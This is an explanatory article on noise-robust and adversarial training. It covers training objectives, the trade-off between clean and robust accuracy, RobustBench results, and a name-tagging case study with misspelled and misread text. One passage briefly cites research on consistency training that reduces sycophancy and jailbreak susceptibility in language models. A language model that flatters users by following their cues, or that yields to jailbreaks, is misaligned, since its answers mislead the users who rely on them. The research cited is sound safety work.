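# Clean Accuracy and Robustness in Noise-Robust Training: Choosing the Noise Rate and Loss Weight, and Reporting Sensitivity to Them

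## Noise-robust training and how its results are measured

Noise-robust training methods expose a machine-learning model to corrupted inputs while it learns, so that it still works when real inputs are corrupted. The corruption may be accidental, such as a typing error, a letter that scanning software misreads, or blur from image compression. It may also be deliberate, as when an attacker slightly changes the pixels of a photograph to make a classifier fail. The result depends largely on how much noise the developers use in training and how heavily they weight the robustness part of the training objective. Both settings affect accuracy on ordinary inputs as well as on corrupted ones.

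A name tagger is a model that marks the people, places and organisations in a text. In the headline "EU, Poland agree on oil import tariffs", it should label "Poland" as a location, and such models are usually right on clean text. *NAT* (Namysl, Behnke and Köhler, 2020) simulated the errors of scanning software, which changed the word to "Po'land". A tagger trained only on clean text then labelled it an organisation.

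A human reader still recognizes a country there, so the correct label has not changed. Input noise therefore differs from label noise, where the inputs are fine but some training labels are wrong. The two problems overlap only when the input noise is so strong that a reader can no longer work out the right label. Namysl and colleagues assume this happens once more than about 20% of the characters are wrong.

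### Three training objectives

A loss is a number that measures how wrong the model's output is on an example. For classification, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct label. In each training step, the software computes the loss on a small batch of examples and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to lower it. A hyperparameter is a setting, such as the amount of noise, that people choose and training steps do not adjust. Developers compare hyperparameter values on a validation set, which they hold back from training, and keep a separate test set for the final score.

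Let x be an input, y its correct label, x̃ an altered copy of x, f(x) the model's output (a probability for each possible label), and L(x, y) the loss. The developers choose the robustness weight α, which is zero or larger.

The augmentation objective applies the ordinary loss to both copies:

L(x, y) + α L(x̃, y)

To make it small, the model has to give the correct label to the clean input and to the noisy one.

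The stability objective replaces the second loss with a penalty D on the difference between the two outputs:

L(x, y) + α D(f(x), f(x̃))

A common choice for D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they become more different. The label y appears only in the first term, so the penalty pushes the model to make similar predictions for the clean and noisy copies, whether or not those predictions are correct.

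Adversarial training uses the ordinary loss, but on the most harmful input available:

L(x̃, y), where x̃ is the input within distance ε of x that makes the loss largest

The perturbation budget ε limits how much an input can be changed, measured for example as the largest change to any one pixel. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) frames adversarial training as two nested problems. The inner problem is to find the input within the budget that gives the highest loss, and the outer problem is to adjust the model to lower that loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates the inner problem, which nobody can solve exactly for a large network. It starts at a random point within the budget, takes several small steps that raise the loss, and moves the input back within the budget whenever a step takes it outside.

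A hypothetical example shows how the augmentation and stability objectives differ. Suppose a tagger chooses between two labels and gives the correct one, "location", a probability of 0.9 for "Poland" and 0.3 for "Po'land". The clean loss is about 0.11 and the noisy loss about 1.20, so with α = 1 the augmentation objective is 1.31. The KL divergence between the two outputs is 0.79, so the stability objective is 0.90. If the tagger instead gives "location" a probability of 0.3 on both copies, the augmentation objective rises to 2.41. The stability objective is 1.20, all of it from the clean loss, because the KL divergence between identical outputs is zero even when both are wrong.

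The penalty needs no labels, so it also suits tasks that have no written correct output. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, trained language models to answer a prompt containing an irrelevant cue, such as the user's own guess, as they answer it without the cue. However, a model can lower this kind of objective by ignoring any difference between the two copies of the input, including useful information, though a typo normally adds none. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, compared four such methods and found that cues pointing to the correct answer lost about as much influence as cues pointing to a wrong one.

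*Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2016) introduced stability training for images. It reports that a classifier gave "fox" a score of 27% on one video frame and 63% on the next, though the two looked identical. The method adds Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation σ at every pixel, and draws a fresh noisy copy at each training step. To save computation, Zheng, Song and colleagues first trained the network in the ordinary way, then added the penalty and adjusted only the final layers.

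Stability training deliberately leaves the ordinary loss off the noisy copy. Training an image-ranking model on noisy copies as extra examples lowered its score on clean images from 7,312 to 6,300 at σ = 0.1 and to 5,065 at σ = 0.2 (pixel values run from 0 to 1). With stability training the score was 7,368. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the stability-trained network matched the ordinary one on clean images, at 77.9% against 77.8%, and reached 67.9% against 61.1% on heavily compressed ones. It had trained on Gaussian noise, so the benefit carried over to a different kind of damage.

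The ranking result is weak evidence against augmentation in general, because it covers one task and two noise levels and varies only σ. A smaller weight on the noisy copies might have done less harm. Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff (2019), in *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training*, found that stability training performed as well as or better than augmentation on ImageNet and depended considerably less on its hyperparameters. In the name-tagging tests of Namysl and colleagues, augmentation performed slightly better than stability training.

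The same α does not mean quite the same thing in the two papers, because their penalties differ. Zheng and colleagues call their penalty for classification a KL divergence, but the formula they give is a cross-entropy. It equals the KL divergence plus the entropy (the spread) of the clean output, so it can also push the model towards more confident answers on clean inputs. Namysl and colleagues use the KL divergence itself.

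### Random and worst-case perturbations

The altered copy x̃ can be drawn at random or produced by an attack, and the augmentation and stability objectives can use either kind. For example, TRADES (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019, *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*) is close to a stability objective in which an attack produces x̃.

Worst-case changes to an input do much more damage than random changes of the same size. If a classifier's decision boundary is a flat surface at distance r from the input, an attacker can move straight towards it and needs a change of length r. Random noise spreads over all d dimensions, and only about 1/√d of its length points towards the boundary, so it has to be about √d times as long to have the same effect. For a 32 by 32 colour image, which has 3,072 values, that factor is about 55. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in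 *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, proved versions of this result up to constant factors and extended it to networks whose boundaries are roughly flat close to the data.

A model can be robust to random noise and still be easy to attack. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, tested this on ImageNet with a one-step attack that could change each pixel by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Under attack, a network with no robustness training had 37.9% accuracy, compared with 34.4% for one trained on random noise and 76.2% for one trained on attacked images.

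Adversarial training protects against random perturbations better than training on random perturbations protects against adversarial ones. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 trained models on worst-case robustness and on probabilistic robustness, which is the probability that a prediction stays correct under a random perturbation. In most cases adversarial training did better on both measures than methods designed for random perturbations, though those methods kept higher clean accuracy. Other methods fall between these two approaches. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes training for robustness to most perturbations within the budget instead of all of them, and *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) gives the most extreme adversarial examples less weight in the loss.

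### Clean and perturbed accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model gets right. For name tagging, the usual measure is the F1 score, which combines the share of real names the model finds with the share of its tags that are correct. Perturbed accuracy is the same measure on inputs altered by a stated kind and amount of noise. It is usually called robust accuracy when an attack produces the alterations.

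Robustness scores need to be reported with the kind and amount of noise because they can vary greatly with both. Kurakin and colleagues trained one network on one-step attacks and measured a clean accuracy of 77.5%. Under a one-step attack with a budget of 8, it scored 75.5%. Under an iterative attack, which takes many small steps, it scored 30.2% with a budget of 2 and 3.1% with a budget of 8. Reporting only that this network is "75% accurate under attack" would be true but nearly useless, because it omits the type of attack and the budget. Scores on text also vary with the kind of noise, though less sharply. One tagger in the study by Namysl and colleagues had an F1 score of 92.05 on clean text, 76.44 on simulated scanning errors, and 75.09 and 87.57 on two collections of misspellings.

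By definition, robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the budget allows the attacker to leave the input unchanged. Measured robust accuracy can still come out higher when the attack is poor. When Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested a network with the same simple attack, it scored 76.6% on clean images and 88.7% on attacked ones. The attack used the correct label to compute each change, and the network had apparently learned to infer the label from the change. Robust accuracy measured with any real attack is therefore an upper bound, which a better attack may lower.

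Random test noise has a milder problem, which is that two draws give slightly different scores. Averaging over several draws deals with it.

### Strength, share and weight

"More noise" can mean three different changes to training. The first is stronger noise on an example, set by the noise rate η (the probability of altering a unit such as a character), the noise level σ, or the budget ε. The second is adding noise to a larger share of the training examples. The third is giving the noisy examples more weight in the loss.

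The strength of the noise is easy to misjudge from the per-character rate. If each character independently has a 10% chance of changing, about 47% of six-letter words contain at least one error.

Kurakin and colleagues wrote a loss that keeps the three apart. In a batch of m images they replace k with attacked versions, and the loss is

[sum of clean losses + λ × (sum of adversarial losses)] / [(m − k) + λk]

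The budget ε sets the strength of the adversarial images, k/m sets their share of the batch, and λ sets their relative weight in the loss. The experiments used m = 32, k = 16 and λ = 0.3, so half the images were adversarial but carried only about 23% of the total weight. If k equals m, λ has no effect because it cancels out. Dividing by the total weight also keeps the size of the loss steady. The plain augmentation objective lacks that division, so raising α can enlarge the training steps as well as change the balance between the loss terms.

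Readers can't tell from a symbol alone which quantity it represents. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) attacks only a selected share of the examples and uses λ to multiply the clean loss, so a larger λ means less emphasis on robustness. It uses α for the step size of the attack.

### Trade-off curves

Because each setting can move both scores, a single trained model says little about a method. A trade-off curve plots clean accuracy on one axis and perturbed accuracy on the other, with one point for each setting. Suppose, to invent an example, that a method gives these results:

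| Robustness weight α | Clean accuracy | Perturbed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95% | 60% |
| 1 | 92% | 75% |
| 5 | 90% | 72% |

One setting dominates another when it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. Here α = 1 dominates α = 5, so there is no reason to choose α = 5 if only these two scores matter. Neither α = 0.5 nor α = 1 dominates the other, because moving from 0.5 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 3 points and raises perturbed accuracy by 15 points.

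Which α is better depends on how often the model will receive noisy inputs. If a fraction p of inputs have this kind of noise, expected accuracy is 95 − 35p with α = 0.5 and 92 − 17p with α = 1. The two are equal at p = 1/6, so α = 1 is better when p is higher. This calculation does not apply to attacks, because an attacker chooses what fraction of inputs to attack.

The trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness can be steep in practice. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) reports that training on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images gave 78.0% accuracy on clean images and 20.9% under one PGD attack. Dropping the clean images from training lowered clean accuracy to 62.3% and raised accuracy under the attack to 39.2%.

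Two methods can also be ranked when one dominates the other, provided that both were tested with the same noise and the gaps are larger than chance variation between training runs. Irpan and colleagues plotted how often a model resisted a user's wrong suggestion against its accuracy on the unmodified questions. Training on the model's own fresh answers beat training on an older model's answers on both measures for every model they tested, except for a tie on resistance with the smallest model.

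## Why robustness can cost clean accuracy, and when it need not

Robustness training often lowers clean accuracy. The drop ranges from nothing to well over 10 percentage points, depending on the task, the amount of training data, the kind of perturbation, the noise and the robustness weight. A regression problem small enough to solve by hand shows how the noise and the robustness weight work.

### An example with an exact solution

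Suppose the correct output y always equals the input x, which has mean 0 and variance 1. The model predicts wx, where w is its only parameter, and the loss is the squared error. On clean inputs the average loss is (1 − w)², which is zero at w = 1. Adding random noise with mean 0 and variance σ² to the input changes the average loss to

(1 − w)² + w²σ²

The second term is the noise that passes through the model into its output. A smaller w lets less noise through, but it also makes the predictions on clean inputs too close to zero.

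The augmentation objective is the clean loss plus α times the noisy loss. The value of w that minimizes it is

w = 1/(1 + s), where s = ασ²/(1 + α)

With σ² = 0.25 in both training and testing, the results are:

| Training objective | w | Clean error | Noisy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean loss only (α = 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Clean and noisy loss (α = 1) | 0.889 | 0.012 | 0.210 |
| Noisy loss only | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

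There is a trade-off because the model has only one w, and w = 1 is best for clean inputs while w = 0.8 is best for noisy ones. Raising α from 0 to 1 achieves 80% of the possible reduction in noisy error but adds only about 31% of the clean error that training on the noisy loss alone would add.

The loss weight α and the noise variance σ² affect w only through s. Training with α = 1 and σ² = 0.25 gives the same model as dropping the clean loss and halving the noise variance to 0.125. The stability objective, with the squared difference between the two outputs as its penalty, also gives w = 1/(1 + s), but with s = ασ². In this example, it can produce the same models as augmentation at different values of α. Someone who compared the two methods at α = 1 would find stability training better on noisy inputs and worse on clean ones, but only because α is scaled differently in the two objectives.

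Raising s eventually stops helping. For test noise with variance 0.25, the noisy error is lowest at s = 0.25. At s = 0.5, the noisy error is 0.222 and the clean error is 0.111, both higher than at s = 0.25.

A higher loss can leave accuracy unchanged. If the task were only to decide whether x is positive, every w above zero would give the same answers, so shrinking w would change neither clean nor noisy accuracy.

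### Noise as a smoothness penalty

In this example w is also the slope of the model, meaning how much the output changes when the input changes by one unit, so the term w²σ² penalizes steep slopes. *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) shows that something similar holds for smooth models in general, including neural networks. With squared error, small noise and plenty of data, training on noisy inputs has the same solution as training on clean inputs with an added penalty of σ² times the average squared slope.

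The derivation approximates the model's output on a noisy input from its value, slope and curvature at the clean input. Averaging the squared error over the noise removes every term in which the noise appears once, because its mean is zero. Two terms proportional to σ² remain, the squared slope and the curvature multiplied by the model's error. Bishop showed that, to this order of approximation, the curvature term vanishes for the best model, because that model predicts the average correct output at each input and its errors there average to zero. A straight line has no curvature, which is why the formula is exact in the linear example. Bishop derived a similar penalty for the cross-entropy loss used in classification.

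For small noise, the augmentation objective approximately equals (1 + α) times the clean loss plus a slope penalty with weight s. Noise and weight can then substitute for each other in any smooth model, not only linear ones. The approximation fails for large noise, where noise and weight may have different effects.

A slope penalty can also raise clean accuracy. Bishop discusses noise mainly as a way to prevent overfitting, where a network fits accidental details of its training examples and does worse on new ones. If a model trained without the penalty is too steep because it has overfitted, smoothing it also helps on clean inputs.

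### Natural error and boundary error

For worst-case perturbations, the TRADES paper by Zhang and colleagues splits the robust error, which is one minus robust accuracy, into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of clean inputs that the model gets wrong. The boundary error is the share of clean inputs that the model gets right but that lie within the budget ε of a point where its answer changes. TRADES trains on a weighted sum of these two errors. A trade-off exists when lowering the boundary error requires a higher natural error.

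Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the conflict is severe. The input is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They divide this range into intervals of width ε, labeled alternately negative and positive. The Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible natural error, makes no mistakes on clean inputs. However, every point is within ε of an interval with the opposite label, so an attacker can change every prediction and the robust error is 1. A classifier that always predicts "positive" is wrong on half the inputs, but no attack can change its prediction, so its natural error and robust error are both 1/2.

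This example depends on a budget so large that the attacker can move a point well into the next interval, where the correct label is different. If the budget were less than a quarter of an interval's width, the Bayes classifier would have the lowest robust error as well as the lowest natural error, so there would be no trade-off. Points near a boundary would still be vulnerable.

### Whether the trade-off is inherent

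Real tasks might still resemble the interval example in a less obvious way. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argue that some features are useful for prediction but easy for an attacker to change. They prove that such features force a trade-off in an artificial task where the label is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time, and each of d weak features is random noise with standard deviation 1 plus a small shift towards the label.

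Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and the shift is 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so the shift is three standard deviations and the sign of the average is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.06 can reverse every shift, and the sign of the average is then wrong 99.9% of the time. The same attack barely affects the strong feature, so a model that uses only that feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

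No model can have both very high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy on this task. A model with 99% clean accuracy, for example, makes only one error in 100 cases. The strong feature is misleading in 5 of those cases, so the model must follow the weak features in at least four of the five. In the other 95 cases, the strong feature is right, but the attack makes the weak features disagree with it. The model still follows the weak features at least 80% of the time, which is now wrong, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%. More training data cannot raise this limit, because it comes from the task.

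Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that standard image datasets do not have this structure. They measured how far each training image is from the nearest image with a different label, defining distance as the largest difference in any one pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. In CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, the smallest such distance was 0.212, compared with a usual attack budget of 0.031 (8 on a scale of 0 to 255). In SVHN, which contains images of house numbers, the smallest distance was 0.094 after they excluded three duplicate or very noisy images.

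When classes are more than 2ε apart, an attacker with budget ε cannot move an image closer to another class than to its own. A classifier that picks the nearest class is then right on every image, clean or attacked. The artificial task has no such classifier, because its classes overlap. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) raise the same objection to both the weak-feature proof and the interval example in *How benign is benign overfitting?*

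The nearest-class argument proves that a good classifier exists, but not that training will find it. That classifier is defined using every image each class could contain, whereas a network learns from a limited sample. Yang and colleagues found large gaps between training and test performance. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 99.8% clean accuracy on the training images and 83.5% on the test images. Under a PGD attack, its accuracy was about 93% on the training images and 43.5% on the test images. A network with standard training had 93.8% clean test accuracy.

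Yang and colleagues closed part of that gap by adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting. With the robustness weight unchanged, dropout raised one TRADES model's clean accuracy on SVHN from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. The gains were smaller on CIFAR-10, where clean accuracy stayed at least 7 points below that of the ordinary network.

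The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Tsipras and colleagues allow that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier may exist for a given dataset, but point out that current models may still get some of their accuracy from fragile features, and robust training would then remove that accuracy. The classifiers that training can find are the ones that matter for choosing settings today.

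### The role of training data

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows that too little data can cause a trade-off even when a perfect model exists and every added example is labelled correctly. A numerical version of the argument uses three inputs and the true rule y = x₁ + x₃. The only training example is (0, 0, 1), with output 1. Many linear rules fit it, and training picks the one with the smallest weights, y = x₃.

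Now add the example (1, 1, 0), whose correct output is also 1. The smallest weights that fit both examples give y = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + x₃. This rule captures half of the effect of x₁, but it also uses x₂, which is irrelevant. If the inputs are uncorrelated with mean 0, and x₁ has variance 1 and x₂ has variance 10, the mean squared error rises from 1 to 2.75. A third example, (0, 1, 0) with output 0, would determine all three weights and reduce the error to zero.

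In experiments on CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the clean-accuracy gap between ordinary and adversarial training shrank as the training set grew. Tsipras and colleagues observed what looks like the opposite trend, in which adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training examples, especially on the handwritten digits of MNIST, and reduced it only with more data. Both patterns can occur in the same task. Raghunathan and colleagues cite theoretical work by Min and colleagues (2020) in which, if the attacker is weak, the gap first grows and then disappears as data increases. If the attacker can change the correct label, a gap remains even with unlimited data.

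Unlabelled data can help as well. In robust self-training, the developers first train an ordinary model and use it to label extra inputs. They then train a robust model on the original and the newly labelled data. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, for linear regression with exact labels and unlimited unlabelled inputs, a version of this method has clean error no higher than ordinary training, and robust error equal to its clean error. They also tested robust self-training on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images:

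| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary, with unlabelled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial, with unlabelled images | 91.8% | 58.5% |

The extra images improved the adversarially trained model on both measures. They also improved the ordinary model, so the fair comparison is between the two models that used them. With the extra images, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 4.6 points, compared with 7.9 without them. The gap shrank considerably, but in the theorem for linear regression it disappears completely. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also stresses the importance of the amount of training data for robust classification.

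Training for some kinds of robustness did not lower clean accuracy in these experiments. Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks on images rotated by up to 30 degrees and shifted by up to about 10% of the image size. Random rotations and shifts raised clean accuracy slightly, from 94.6% to 95.1%. Accuracy under the most harmful rotation and shift found by grid search rose from 0.2% to 67.7%. Training on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts raised this worst-case accuracy to 73.9%, with 95.0% clean accuracy. A rotated photograph is still a plausible photograph, so this training may teach the network something that also helps on ordinary test images.

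### Hard examples and sensitivity

Recent work looks to particular training examples to explain the drop in clean accuracy. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* that attacks make hard examples much harder while leaving easy ones easy. Suppose a model's score for an example is the log of the odds it gives the correct label, and an attack lowers every score by 1. For an easy example with a score of 5, the loss rises from 0.007 to 0.018. For a hard example with a score of 1, it rises from 0.31 to 0.69. Adversarial training therefore puts even more emphasis on hard examples than ordinary training does.

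Lee and colleagues tracked the 10,000 hardest CIFAR-10 training images during adversarial training. Late in training, after a scheduled drop in the learning rate, the network began to fit attacked versions of these images. Its robust accuracy on test images fell quickly at the same time, which suggests that it was memorizing the hard images without learning anything general from them. Leaving hard images out of the later part of training raised robust accuracy on the test set.

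These results concern robust accuracy more than clean accuracy. Sanyal and colleagues offer a related explanation for the loss of accuracy on clean inputs. They found that robust training leaves some training examples unfitted, including mislabelled images and correctly labelled but unusual ones. Not fitting an unusual dog lowers clean accuracy because the test set contains similar dogs, whereas not fitting a cat labelled "dog" does no harm.

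If a few examples cause much of the loss in clean accuracy, training may not need the same perturbation budget for every example. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, identified CIFAR-10 training images whose predicted class an attack could change with a tenth of the usual budget. Weakening the perturbation on these images during training hardly changed the network's robustness, and a suitable reduced strength improved clean accuracy. Weakening it on the other images greatly reduced robustness. Full-strength attacks on images already close to the decision boundary therefore seem to reduce clean accuracy while adding little robustness, at least for the small network in this experiment.

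A more accurate model may also be less robust because it reacts more strongly to small differences. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that smaller perturbations could fool the more accurate ones. A model that separates similar dog breeds has to respond to subtle details, which an attacker can change.

Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, studied this effect in the last layer of a network. The usual last layer scores each class by a weighted sum of the network's internal features. An alternative measures the distance from those features to a typical point for each class and picks the nearest class. Wang trained both kinds in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10. Under a small attack, the usual layer's accuracy collapsed, while the distance-based layer kept most of its accuracy. The distance-based layer reacts less to a given change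 in the features, which also makes it worse at telling similar classes apart. In the linear example, a smaller w likewise reduced the effect of noise but weakened the response to real differences in x.

### The size of the gap on RobustBench

RobustBench is a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers. It tests them with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, and lowers a model's score if another attack does more damage. For CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, the top model has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. The ordinary model on the leaderboard has 94.78% and 0%. The ordinary model therefore has 5.2% natural error and 94.8% boundary error, while the top model has 6.3% and 20.0%.

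The 1.1-point difference in clean accuracy understates the loss from robustness, because the robust model is a much larger network and was trained on 300 million additional synthetic images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 robust models on RobustBench with ordinary models, including ones with the same or a closely related architecture. The gaps below are how many percentage points lower the robust models' clean accuracy was on average. A budget in total size limits the overall length of the change across all pixels, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

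| Dataset and budget | Gap to the same or a related architecture | Gap to exactly the same architecture | Gap between the ten most robust models and the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 7.6 | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 in total size | 3.5 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 17.5 | 14.0 | 21.2 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 8.5 | 8.5 | 13.1 |

Robust training lowers clean accuracy much more on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 at the same perturbation budget. The top CIFAR-100 model on RobustBench has 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.66% robust accuracy. This fits the sensitivity explanation, since separating 100 classes requires finer distinctions than separating 10. But CIFAR-100 also has fewer training images per class, and Bunzel's averages cannot separate the two causes.

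The averages have other limits. Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from published papers and model collections instead of retraining the networks, so training methods and data can differ between the two sides of a comparison. The ImageNet baselines include networks trained with older recipes, and newer recipes would probably widen the gap. The averages also include many old models, and the newest models on RobustBench date from 2024.

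Progress on CIFAR-10 suggests that much of the early loss in clean accuracy was avoidable. On RobustBench, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues has 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy. The current top model is 6.5 points better on clean images and almost 30 points better under attack, but it uses a larger network and far more training data. MixedNUTS, another entry, combines a robust network with an ordinary one and reaches 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy. It is 1.5 points better than the top model on clean images and 4 points worse under attack.

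RobustBench has only one ordinary CIFAR-10 model for comparison, and Bunzel notes that papers on robust training rarely report a matching ordinary baseline. Developers can measure how much clean accuracy their chosen settings lose on their own task by training the same network on the same data without the robustness objective. The loss is the difference in clean accuracy, averaged over several training runs.

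## A full example with misspelled and misread text

Namysl and colleagues trained name taggers with and without a robustness objective, then varied the noise rate η and the robustness weight α. Their main dataset, English CoNLL 2003, has 14,041 training sentences and 3,453 test sentences.

The tagger uses pretrained embeddings to turn each word into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and context, and a smaller network uses those numbers to choose the labels. In the main model, the embeddings came from FLAIR, which processes text character by character, and GloVe, which stores one list of numbers for each word in its vocabulary. Training left the embeddings fixed and changed only the smaller network, which could learn to make better use of the embeddings of damaged words.

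### The noise model

A character confusion matrix is a table with one row for each character. The row for "l", for example, gives the probabilities that "l" stays the same, turns into "1", turns into "i", and so on. The table also includes the symbol ε, which stands for "nothing", so that it can represent deletions (a character turns into ε) and insertions (ε turns into a character).

To corrupt a word, the software takes three steps:

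1. It puts an ε before the first letter and after every letter, so "Poland" becomes εPεoεlεaεnεdε.
2. For each of these 13 symbols, it draws a replacement from the matching row of the matrix. Most draws leave the symbol unchanged.
3. It removes every ε that is left and joins up the remaining characters.

Changing the ε after "o" to an apostrophe gives "Po'land", changing "d" to ε gives "Polan", and changing "l" to "1" gives "Po1and".

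Researchers can estimate a realistic matrix by aligning scanned text with a corrected transcript and counting the differences. Such pairs take a lot of work to produce, and the errors depend on the scanning software, so Namysl and colleagues used their estimated matrix mainly for testing and trained on simpler, uniform noise. Under uniform noise, each letter has a probability of η/3 of disappearing and η/3 of changing into another character, with all others equally likely. Each gap between letters and each end of the word has a probability of η/3 of gaining a random character.

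At η = 10%, a letter survives with probability 93.3% and a gap stays empty with probability 96.7%. "Poland" has six letters and seven gaps, so it stays unchanged with probability 0.933⁶ × 0.967⁷, or about 52%. On average it picks up 0.63 errors, slightly more than 10% of its length. At η = 100% the text is unreadable, but a third of the letters still survive, so the setting's name is a little misleading at the top of its range.

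Namysl and colleagues corrupted the clean test sentences in two ways. They simulated scanning errors with a matrix estimated from the output of Tesseract, a widely used program for reading scanned pages. They also replaced words with real misspellings from two published lists. On the English test set, the scanning errors changed 8.9% of characters and 35.6% of words. Training at η = 10% therefore used about as much noise as this test contained, but of a different kind.

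### The main comparison

The main comparison used α = 1.0 and η = 10% for both robustness objectives. The table gives F1 scores for the English tagger and a tagger trained on GermEval 2014, a German dataset with 24,000 training sentences.

| Dataset | Training objective | Clean text | Scanning errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| English CoNLL 2003 | Standard | 92.05 | 76.44 |
| English CoNLL 2003 | Augmentation | 92.56 | 84.79 |
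| English CoNLL 2003 | Stability | 91.99 | 84.39 |
| GermEval 2014 | Standard | 85.05 | 58.64 |
| GermEval 2014 | Augmentation | 84.84 | 72.02 |
| GermEval 2014 | Stability | 84.43 | 70.15 |

Scanning errors lowered the score of the English tagger trained the standard way by 15.6 points. Augmentation halved the drop to 7.8 points and raised clean F1 by 0.51 over standard training. On GermEval, however, augmentation lowered clean F1 by 0.21 and stability training lowered it by 0.62.

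The GermEval losses are small compared with the gains. If F1 averaged across texts as accuracy does, which is roughly true, stability training would raise overall F1 once more than about 5% of the text contained scanning errors, and augmentation would do so above about 1.5%. Someone whose text is almost always typed and proofread might still prefer the ordinary tagger.

Namysl and colleagues tested eight combinations of dataset and embeddings. Augmentation raised F1 on text with scanning errors by 8.4 to 13.4 points, and stability training raised it by 8.0 to 11.5. Clean F1 changed by at most 0.62 points. On average, it rose by 0.20 with augmentation and fell by 0.15 with stability training. Augmentation beat stability training in seven of the eight combinations on clean text and in seven on text with scanning errors.

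The authors call the values of α and η in this comparison "rather arbitrary" and say they wanted to show that both objectives were useful and flexible. Arbitrary values are enough to show this, because if training on noisy text gains 8 points or more with untuned values, it would probably gain at least as much with tuned ones. The ranking of the two objectives is less secure, because they were only 0.4 points apart on English scanning errors, and a different α could change either score by that much.

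The different scaling of α in the two objectives probably doesn't fully explain the ranking. In the linear example, this difference made stability training better on noisy inputs and worse on clean ones, but here augmentation usually did better on both. Still, the main comparison doesn't rule out that other values would reverse the ranking.

### Varying the noise rate and the weight

For the sensitivity analysis, Namysl and colleagues retrained the English tagger with many combinations of η and α. *Robust Information Extraction From Unstructured Documents* (Namysł, 2023), a doctoral dissertation that includes this work, gives the full grid. They used noise rates of 1%, 10%, 20% and so on to 100%, and trained a further set of models on the scanning-error matrix itself. The weights were 0.5, 1, 2 and 5. That makes 48 combinations for each objective, plus the ordinary tagger at α = 0.

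The best scores came from η between 10% and 30% and α between 0.5 and 2.0. Most of the noise-trained models matched or beat the ordinary tagger on clean text, but clean scores were lower at α = 5.0. Some drop is expected there, because in the augmentation objective the loss on clean text gets only a sixth of the total weight, compared with half at α = 1.0.

Every non-zero noise rate improved F1 on scanning errors, even η = 1%, at which only about 6% of six-letter words contain an error. At η = 30%, about 87% do. A tagger can evidently learn from a small number of damaged words, and it can also handle noisy copies in which almost every long word is damaged, as long as it is trained on the clean copies too.

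Namysl and colleagues also varied the amount of noise in the test text. As the noise increased, scores fell more slowly for the noise-trained taggers than for the others, so the advantage of noise training grew. Training on the scanning-error matrix, which matched the test noise exactly, was at most slightly better than training on uniform noise.

The arbitrary values in the main comparison both fall within their best ranges, although η = 10% is at the bottom of its range, so they were a reasonable choice for the English tagger. The sweep doesn't show whether they were reasonable for the other taggers, because it covered only one dataset and one set of embeddings. The authors picked that model because it had scored well and was quick enough to train many times. GermEval had the largest loss of clean accuracy in the main comparison. A smaller α might have removed that loss, but the sweep did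 not include GermEval.

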